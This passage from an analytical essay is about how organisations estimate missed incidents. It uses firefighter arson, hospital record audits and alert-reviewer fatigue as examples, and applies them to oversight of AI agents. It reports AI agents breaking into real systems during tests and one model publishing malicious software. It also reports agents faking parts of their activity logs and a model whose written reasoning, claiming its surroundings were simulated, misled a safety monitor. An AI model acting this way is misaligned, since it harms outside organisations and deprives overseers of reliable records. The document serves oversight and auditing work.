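Boredom can also produce false alarms. In June 1999, a volunteer fire department in Tennessee answered its first call in two months, a fire in a vacant house. One firefighter died in the attic, where he had been spreading petrol to make the fire bigger. Six other volunteers pleaded guilty to helping set it, according to The Awl. Claims Journal (2013) describes a 19-year-old volunteer who allegedly told the authorities he had started a fire because he wanted to fight one. Matthew Hinds-Aldrich, who wrote a national report on the problem, called that a common motive.

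Some firefighters set fires for money. The International Association of Fire Chiefs' *Arsonists among us* lists overtime and call-out pay among the motives, along with wanting to use their training or look like heroes. In 2017, police in Sicily accused 15 volunteer firefighters of setting fires or arranging fake emergency calls to earn €10 an hour. The police became suspicious because the group had answered about 120 calls, while other teams had answered about 40.

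Very few firefighters commit arson. An investigation of some 1,500 suspicious fires in New South Wales between 2001 and 2004 led to charges against 50 people, and 11 of them, more than a fifth, were volunteer firefighters, according to the Australian Institute of Criminology. That is about one in 6,300 of the state's 69,000 rural fire service members. In the United States, police arrest more than 100 firefighters a year for arson (CUNY Graduate School of Journalism's *The Minds Behind the Fire*), or about one in 10,000.

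Reviewers of AI alerts may escalate harmless ones out of boredom. Paying them for each escalation would add a financial motive, so they should earn the same whatever they find. If the company assigns alerts at random, it can compare reviewers' escalation rates fairly and look more closely at anyone who escalates three times as often as colleagues. That person may be inventing problems, or the colleagues may be missing real ones.

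### Supervising agents, monitors and cars

Coding agents often ask a person for permission before they run a command or change a file. As a result, people can stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier figure of 93%.

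Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Users do reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, perhaps because they read plans more carefully than single commands, or perhaps only because they have more opinions about plans.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

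That decline looks like the one Mackworth found, and fatigue may explain it. But by then the testers had also seen at least 50 requests, nearly all of them harmless, so they may have raised their threshold or stopped reading. They had less to lose than most developers because they weren't working on their own code, though they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic published the results to explain why an automated check would replace most of these requests, so it had a reason to make human review look bad.

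AI companies publish little about how many alerts their internal monitors raise or how long reviewers spend on each one. The closest parallel is network security, where analysts sort through long queues of alerts, most of them false positives. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes this work as tedious and monotonous. A reviewer who had to clear 1,000 alerts in an eight-hour shift would have about 29 seconds for each.

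The people who supervise driverless cars have almost nothing to do until they suddenly have to act. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's supervisor had been looking at a phone, and criticised Uber for doing too little to counter complacency among its supervisors. Uber had recently cut the number of supervisors in each car from two to one.

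### Planting known cases in the queue

Airports in many countries test their screeners by inserting fake weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. A screener who spots one learns immediately that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. An AI company could test its reviewers the same way, by planting test cases among their alerts.

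Suppose a queue of 1,000 alerts contains 5 real incidents. Adding 45 seeded cases raises the share of alerts worth catching from 0.5% to 50/1,045, or 4.8%. If the reviewers catch 36 of the 45, their estimated detection rate is 80%. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/45), or about 12 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 68% and 92%. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 246 seeded cases, which the company could spread over several weeks.

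Seeded test incidents let the company estimate how many real incidents its reviewers miss, since it otherwise knows only how many they catch. The seeds don't reveal incidents that the monitor never flagged, which only an audit of unflagged logs can find.

Seeding may also make reviewers more alert. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment, adding seeded examples raised detection of the other targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant rise in false alarms. But when all the seeds contained one letter, the students got no better at finding the other target letter. So an AI company that seeds its queue only with data leaks should not expect reviewers to get better at noticing deception.

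Other results are less encouraging. Wolfe's team tried seven remedies for missed targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and these bursts also increased false alarms (*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*). Chen and Howe (2016) compared seeding with having two people read every image, at the same total workload (*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*). In their more realistic experiment, seeding increased correct detections and false alarms, and they did not recommend a clinical trial. They also note that the benefit of a burst wears off within a few dozen cases, which favours spreading seeds throughout a shift.

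These experiments used far more seeds than the example above. Chen and Howe raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, but adding 45 seeds to 1,000 alerts raises it only to 4.8%, which researchers still class as rare. A programme of that size would measure detection reasonably well but might do little to improve it. Raising the share to 25% would take about 327 seeds and add a third to the workload. Going much further would create another problem, because people raise more false alarms when nearly every case contains a target, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010).

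Reviewers may also learn to recognise the seeds. If they recognised 18 of the 45 as tests and flagged them all, then caught 18 of the other 27, the overall score would still be 80%, but they would have caught only 67% of the seeds they thought might be real. Seeds based on past incidents, with new names and details, are harder to recognise than invented ones. The company can check how recognisable its seeds are by asking a few reviewers to guess which alerts are tests. It should tell staff that it uses seeds, and remove each one from the queue before anyone acts on it, especially if an escalation could lead to a call to the police.

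### Breaks, caps and filters

The evidence for breaks is strongest for people who watch something live. Mackworth's results suggest changing tasks or resting after about 30 minutes. The right interval is less certain for reviewers who work through a queue at their own pace, but a company could find it by comparing how many seeded test cases reviewers catch at different points in a shift.

An easier measure is to let reviewers reverse a decision. In simple searches, people sometimes miss things because they get used to pressing "nothing there" and press it too quickly. Chen and Howe cite research in which letting people correct their answers eliminated this error, though it did not help in harder searches.

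A cap limits how many alerts each reviewer receives. Suppose a reviewer with 29 seconds per alert recognises 60% of real incidents, while one with more than two minutes recognises 90% (both percentages are invented). Checking all 1,000 alerts would find 3 of the 5 incidents on average. Checking only the monitor's 200 highest-ranked alerts would find 3.6 on average if they include 4 of the 5 incidents. If the monitor ranks badly, the cap discards real incidents before anyone sees them, so the company should have someone check a random sample of the alerts below the cut-off.

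A second automated filter can remove false alarms without a fixed limit. *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* describes an algorithm that compared heart alarms with the patient's blood pressure. It suppressed 59.7% of false critical alarms. It also suppressed 9.4% of the true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, but no other true alarms. A filter that removed the same share of false alarms from the example queue, and no real incidents, would cut the reviewer's workload by more than half, to about 406 alerts. Only 1.2% of those would be real.

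The automated check in Anthropic's experiment blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The company's figures also make it possible to work out how much the human testers would have added to it:

| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers and the check together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed, instead of 6. A person who approves every action may therefore add very little to a good filter. People would probably be more useful if they reviewed only the few cases that the filter flagged as uncertain and had enough time to investigate each one.

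### Feedback and credit

Mackworth found that telling people how they were doing reduced the decline in their performance. When targets are rare, however, telling people the answer after every case makes them more reluctant to report. Caruso and colleagues suggest this is because most of the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Periodic summaries did not have this effect, though all the evidence on them came from a single publication. A company could therefore give immediate feedback on seeded cases and summarise the rest once a week.

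Telling people they have missed more targets than they really have also makes them more willing to report one. A company that did this would be lying to its reviewers about their work, and they would have good reason to distrust later feedback. Discussing a selection of real missed incidents each week might have some of the same effect without the deception.

Reviewers also need to know that a reasonable false alarm will not count against them. Rewards affect what people look for. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets more quickly and accurately when rewards differed between targets, although rarity still had a stronger effect than reward. The experiment did not reward false alarms, so it only indirectly supports protecting reviewers who raise them.

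A company can credit reviewers for good reasoning, even on false alarms, by asking them to write a sentence or two about what looked wrong before they learn the outcome. A colleague who also doesn't know the outcome can then judge the reasoning. A reviewer who escalated an agent's attempt to delete a database would get credit even if the database turned out to be a disposable copy, while one who escalated every deletion without explanation would not. The company could introduce this for half of its reviewers and compare how many seeded cases each half catches and how many harmless alerts each half escalates.

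## Measuring what goes unreported, as hospitals do

A company can't use planted test cases to learn about incidents that never set off an alert. Hospitals have the same problem with injuries that no nurse or doctor reports. Researchers can still count many of those injuries from patients' records, which hospitals keep whether or not anyone files a report. AI systems can leave even fuller records, so the same method should work well for AI incidents.

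### Searching patients' records for clues

Researchers search the records of a random sample of patients for harm, then calculate the capture rate, which is the share of that harm that appears in the hospital's reporting system.

Reading every page takes too long to do routinely, so many researchers search for "triggers", entries that often accompany harm. The best-known list is the Global Trigger Tool, which the nonprofit Institute for Healthcare Improvement developed in 2003. Two or three trained staff, usually nurses and pharmacists, look for triggers such as an abnormal laboratory result, an order to stop a drug, or the use of an antidote. They use a trigger only to decide where to read more closely. If a patient received an antidote to a blood thinner, for example, they check whether the patient had been bleeding. A doctor then confirms any harm.

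*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three methods of finding injuries, using the records of 795 patients at three American hospitals with strong safety programmes. The trigger tool found 354 injuries, software that scans discharge codes found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reports contained 4. These add up to exactly the study's combined total of 393, so either no two methods found the same injury or the study credited each injury to only one method. In the second case, staff may have reported a few more than 4.

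A fuller review at one of the hospitals supports the low figure. The trigger tool there identified 94.9% of the patients who had suffered harm, and the voluntary reports identified none. The fuller review would still have missed any harm that nobody wrote down.

### Two federal studies, ten years apart

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) applied the method nationally. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) starts from a random sample of 780 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, who left hospital in October 2008. After a first screening of the records, doctors reviewed 420 cases and found 302 injuries. The investigators asked the hospitals whether each injury was in their reporting systems. The hospitals answered for 293 injuries and had reports of 40 of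 them, or 14%.

Staff were no better at reporting the worst injuries. They reported 2 of the 18 that killed or permanently disabled a patient. They reported every fall but only 1 of 17 injuries involving catheters, so a manager who relied on the reports would have misjudged both how common harm was and which dangers were common.

The true capture rate may have been somewhat higher, because the hospitals were searching for two-year-old reports and may have feared liability for handing them over. The study also counted side effects that nobody could have prevented. It therefore does not show that staff concealed 86% of their mistakes.

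In 2025, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* repeated the exercise for patients who left hospital in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had captured 94 (35%) of the 266 injuries they gave responses about and missed 49%. Investigators could not tell whether hospitals had captured the other 16%.

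The rise from 14% to 35% doesn't show that staff became more willing to report, because the new study counted other kinds of surveillance as well as incident reports. Hospitals most often flagged the 94 injuries by reviewing records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%). Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 injuries to the authorities, but they reported only 5.

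### Why nurses and doctors stay silent

In the 2012 study, hospital administrators gave reasons for each unreported injury. For 62% of all injuries, they thought staff had not seen the event as reportable, for example because nobody had made a visible mistake, the harm was a known side effect, or such events were common. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported, and administrators suspected that staff had lacked time or had each assumed a colleague would file. None of the 34 hospitals that HHS OIG interviewed had a list of events that staff must report.

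These are managers' guesses about their employees, and managers are unlikely to answer that their staff were afraid. Staff gave a different picture in a survey of more than 600 American hospitals that the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality published in 2018. Only 47% of answers to questions about blame were favourable, the lowest score for any topic, and more than half of respondents had not filed a report in the past year.

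Sue Evans and colleagues surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses in South Australia in a study published in 2006. The barrier both groups named most often was never hearing what came of a report (58% of doctors and 62% of nurses). Nurses were much more familiar with the system. Among nurses, 89% had filed a report at some time and 88% knew how to get the form, compared with 64% and 43% of doctors. In the 2012 federal study, nurses had filed 31 of the 40 reports.

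Better training would close only part of this gap. For a 2005 study, the sociologist Justin Waring interviewed 28 specialist doctors at an English hospital and found that many saw errors as an inevitable part of medicine and incident forms as paperwork for managers. Doctors who think this way have little reason to learn where to find the form.

These reasons change different parts of the threshold formula. Doubt about what counts lowers p, the reporter's belief that the event is a real incident. Lost time and fear of a manager raise k, the burden of filing. Silence from the receiver lowers v, the reporter's estimate of the chance that a true report will be upheld. A hospital that promises immunity but leaves staff unsure what to report has addressed only k. AI companies probably need the list of reportable events just as much, since the OpenAI staff who saw agents reaching the internet in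 May 2026 did not recognise what it meant.

### Reports as weapons

Some people file reports to get a colleague into trouble. Many British hospitals have used reporting software called Datix, and "I'll Datix you" has become a threat.

*When Safety Event Reporting Is Seen as Punitive: "I've been PSN-ed!"*, a 2021 American study by V. Ramana Feeser and colleagues, tried to measure how often reports blame individuals. The title quotes a staff complaint that refers to the Patient Safety Net (PSN) system. Three experts read 513 reports from the first half of 2019 and judged 25% punitive, meaning that they seemed to blame an individual, 68% not punitive and 7% unclear. Punitive reports were far more likely than the others to concern an employee's behaviour (38% against 2%) and less likely to concern equipment (4% against 19%).

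The experts judged the wording, so their figure does not show how many reporters meant to hurt someone. A hostile report can also be accurate. But if a quarter of reports read like accusations, staff will see being named as a punishment, and those who are reported may retaliate with hostile reports of their own. A form can discourage accusations by asking what happened and what made it possible before it asks who was involved. At an AI company, someone other than the two teams' managers should read any report that one team files about another team's agent.

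### The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught

In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, meant to give a 75-year-old patient a sedative before a scan. She overrode a safeguard on the drug cabinet, overlooked several warnings, and gave the patient a drug that paralyses the muscles. The patient died. Vaught told colleagues about the mistake as soon as she realised what she had done.

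The hospital dismissed Vaught and settled with the patient's family, but did not tell regulators about the fatal error. Regulators learned of it from an anonymous tip in October 2018. Prosecutors charged Vaught the following February, and in March 2022 a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation. The hospital had to submit a plan of correction to keep its Medicare funding, but nobody prosecuted it. Vaught therefore suffered far more for an error she had admitted than the hospital did for keeping quiet about it.

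The American Nurses Association warned that the verdict would discourage honest reporting. The risk is greatest for mistakes that nobody else has noticed, because the nurse's report may be the only evidence. It is uncertain how far reporting fell. Nurses may say in a survey that they would now hesitate to report, but a hospital would need record reviews from before and after the verdict to find out whether they did. Without waiting for such evidence, Kentucky passed a law in 2024 that shields health workers from criminal charges for most errors, though not for gross negligence or deliberate misconduct.

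### Does feedback help, and does more reporting make care safer?

Evans and colleagues (2007) followed up their survey with the best trial of feedback, at six South Australian hospitals. Ten units received training, a one-page form, the option of reporting by telephone or anonymously, and more feedback, while ten others carried on as before. The units that received the changes filed about 60 more reports per 10,000 days of ward care than the others, and about 40 more per 10,000 emergency visits. Nurses accounted for nearly all of the increase on the wards, but doctors also reported more in the emergency departments.

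The researchers did not assign units at random, and because they changed several things at once, nobody can tell how much the feedback contributed. For a Cochrane review, Elena Parmelli and colleagues (2012) looked for rigorous studies of any method of increasing clinical incident reports. They found only four that qualified and judged them too weak to guide practice.

Evidence on non-punitive rules is weaker still. Since 2004, Danish law has required hospital staff to report certain events and barred employers and authorities from punishing them because of a report. Reports increased enormously over the next decade, but there was no comparison group, and Denmark extended the duty to general practice and nursing homes in 2010.

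It is also unclear whether patients benefit. Ann-Marie Howell and colleagues (2015) analysed 5.9 million reports from English hospitals. Hospitals tended to file more reports when staff said they received feedback and trusted the system to keep reports confidential, although the correlations were weak. Hospitals that filed more did not have lower death rates. In the United States, HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* reports that 27% of Medicare patients suffered harm in October 2008 and 25% in October 2018.

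One explanation is that hospitals act on so few of the reports they already have. In the 2012 study, the 40 reports led to 28 investigations and 5 changes of policy, or one change for every 59 injuries. If the hospitals had captured twice as many injuries and followed them up at the same rate, about 3% of all injuries would have led to a change. In the follow-up, investigators had enough information to trace 48 captured injuries. Hospitals had investigated 17 of them and made improvements after 11. A reporting system with money for only one reform might do better to hire investigators than to collect more reports.

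### Counting an AI system's missed incidents

An AI company can review logs as a hospital reviews records. Suppose its staff reported 100 incidents last year, each in a different session, and that another 200,000 sessions attracted no report or alert. The company draws 2,000 of these unflagged sessions at random, and trained reviewers find 4 incidents in them. The calculation is:

missed incidents = 200,000 × 4/2,000 = 400

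capture rate = reported / (reported + missed) = 100 / (100 + 400) = 20%.

Chance can strongly affect a count as small as four incidents. The exact Poisson interval, a standard method for counts of rare events, puts the average number of incidents in samples of this size between about 1.1 and 10.2. If the true average were below 1.1, a sample would contain four or more incidents less than 2.5% of the time. If it were above 10.2, a sample would contain four or fewer less than 2.5% of the time. Multiplying the unrounded limits by 100 gives between 109 and 1,024 missed incidents, and a capture rate between 9% and 48%.

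This range is imprecise but enough to reject a claim that the company catches most of its incidents. A sample ten times as large with 40 incidents would narrow it to 16–26%. If a sample of 2,000 sessions contained no incidents, the company could still plausibly have missed up to about 300.

The estimate also depends on how many incidents the reviewers miss. If they recognise only 80% of the incidents they read, the 4 they found imply 5 in the sample, 500 overall and a capture rate of 17%. The company can estimate the reviewers' recognition rate by seeding the sample with test cases. Two reviewers should read each session independently, using a definition of an incident that the company fixed before drawing the sample. Otherwise, a lenient reviewer could raise the capture rate by classifying fewer events as incidents.

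Triggers make the search more efficient. For an AI agent, they might include a connection to a public internet address, a password that its task did not require, a restored backup, or a job that somebody stopped by hand. Suppose 10,000 of the 200,000 sessions contain a trigger. Reviewers read 1,000 of those and find 36 incidents, which implies about 360 in that group, with a range of roughly 250 to 500. They also read 1,000 of the other 190,000 and find none. The first estimate is fairly precise, but the second group could still contain as many as 570 incidents. A company that searches only for triggers will therefore learn nothing about the failures it did not expect.

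### Why a rise in reports shows nothing by itself

Suppose the same company receives 200 reports the next year, up from 100. The company can't tell from the count alone whether failures increased or people became more willing to report them. The same was true of the rise in US controllers' error reports, and ten of the hospital administrators in the 2012 study described this difficulty. The company can distinguish the two explanations by checking a sample of unflagged sessions, in this example 20,000 each year.

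| | First year | Second year, if staff report more | Second year, if agents fail more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Missed incidents in the sample | 40 | 30 | 80 |
| Estimated missed incidents in all | 400 | 300 | 800 |
| Estimated total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Capture rate | 20% | 40% | 20% |

With samples of 2,000, the company would expect to find 3 missed incidents in one case and 8 in the other, a difference that chance could easily obscure. A regulator that wants to judge a reform after one year therefore has to pay for a large sample or concentrate on sessions with triggers.

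### What companies found in their old logs

The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 led several companies to disclose incidents from earlier tests. Anthropic published the most detail about its search. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began the search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. The earliest was in April. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

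The search missed one incident because the AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. According to Anthropic, a first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then read. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

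One person spending a minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts would have needed about 77 working years to read them, so Anthropic had little choice but to use a model. But a model reviewer shares some of the weaknesses of the model it reviews. When Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the worst incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. Without Mythos 5's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

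A random sample would not have been enough here. Only six of the 141,006 runs were affected, so a sample of 2,000 would have had an 8% chance of including even one. Random sampling suits failures that happen hundreds of times a year, but very rare and serious ones call for a search of every run.

Anthropic's ordinary checks had caught none of the four incidents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company acknowledges that it had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, after the fact. It also found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because Claude had believed it was in a simulation. But by September it had concluded that the models had explained away good evidence that the targets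 were real.

Other companies disclosed less about how they had searched:

| Company | What it disclosed | How the incident came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four incidents, January to July | Its own search of old logs |
| OpenAI | Incidents in two outside testers' evaluations | The testers told OpenAI |
| Meta | One break-in during a test | A news report, which Meta confirmed |
| Google | Three break-ins in May | Google knew in July and confirmed them in September, after a newspaper asked |

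OpenAI (2026) said that Britain's AI Security Institute and Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, had each reported an incident to it. Willison (2026), a software developer who has collected these cases, quotes Google's reason for staying silent, which was that its model had done no harm and had stopped each time it realised that the target was real. The break-ins at all four companies took place in Irregular's tests. A company that looked only at its own logs could have mistaken the problem for an isolated configuration error.

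OpenAI's logs contained warnings it had not followed up on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June about agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. In its technical report, OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

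Outsiders also kept finding activity that OpenAI had not disclosed. After researchers discovered its agents on a German wiki, they found traces of the agents on 12 more websites, some from before and after the period their first report covered, according to Fortune (2026). The Wikimedia Foundation then searched its records and found edits by OpenAI's agents and failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool. Victims' logs are a useful check on a company's own search because the company doesn't choose what is in them.

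Anthropic's openness made it look worse than companies that searched less, just as carmakers that detect the most crashes look the most dangerous. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* adds that almost no other developer could run a search on this scale.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

A company that samples its own logs could choose a flattering sample or define incidents narrowly, so someone else should check the results. In 2026, AI companies began letting outside evaluators work on their premises, under terms that differ in important ways.

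In METR's first investigation at OpenAI, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood spent only six days there after the Hugging Face breach and looked mostly at a single week, according to METR's account, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. METR did include a statement that, except where the text noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Such a statement is easy to include and lets readers know whether the redactions could have changed the conclusions.

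Anthropic gave METR wider access to investigate the four incidents. Their first agreement ran for eight weeks and could be extended. It covered transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and let employees share confidential information. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organisations that would work inside the company.

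| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Within a scope that OpenAI and each assessor agree |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto a report | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |

Access to unpublished material has already changed what METR could conclude. In October it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring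 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Money is another possible source of pressure. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Goodfire is a commercial start-up in which Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, has invested. Even an unpaid evaluator can face pressure, because a company that dislikes a report can decline to renew the arrangement. Bank examiners do not face this risk because they work for the government, which charges banks for supervision, and a bank cannot choose or dismiss them. However, their findings usually stay secret, while METR can publish its own.

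Neither announcement committed the company to regularly estimating its capture rate. An embedded evaluator could produce this estimate without much extra access, as long as the evaluator draws the sample. The company would hand over a complete list of session numbers before the evaluator picked 2,000 at random, so it could not know in advance which sessions to alter.

### What companies must log and keep

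The list of sessions matters as much as the logs. Anthropic's first search failed because some runs were missing from the set it examined. A company should therefore record that each session took place, even if it keeps nothing else about it, and state how many sessions it could not sample.

For each session, an auditor needs the model's exact version, its instructions and permissions, every action it took, and the result of each action. Network traffic should go into a separate log that the agent cannot alter, because OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs. The company should also keep the model's written reasoning. Auditors should be able to read the actions without it, because the reasoning misled the monitor in the Mythos 5 case.

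Logging must also work when safeguards are off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that stopped Anthropic's filters from blocking dangerous requests and from recording what they flagged. The setting was used on platforms where contractors rated Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access, and the only way to find dangerous exchanges afterwards was to search the raw transcripts.

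Companies should also keep dismissed alerts, with the name of whoever dismissed each one and the reason. Without these records, nobody could study the 27 June decision at OpenAI. Anthropic found its January incident about seven months later, so a company that deletes logs after 30 or 90 days would often lose them before anyone knew to look. Keeping logs of tests and training runs for at least two years would be safer.

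Keeping customers' conversations for two years would create a large store of private material that could leak or be subpoenaed, and some business customers' contracts forbid any retention. Companies could begin with their own tests, training runs and internal agents, where most of the incidents of 2026 occurred and no customer's privacy is at stake. For customers' sessions, they could draw the random sample within days, remove names and other identifying details, and keep only the sample.
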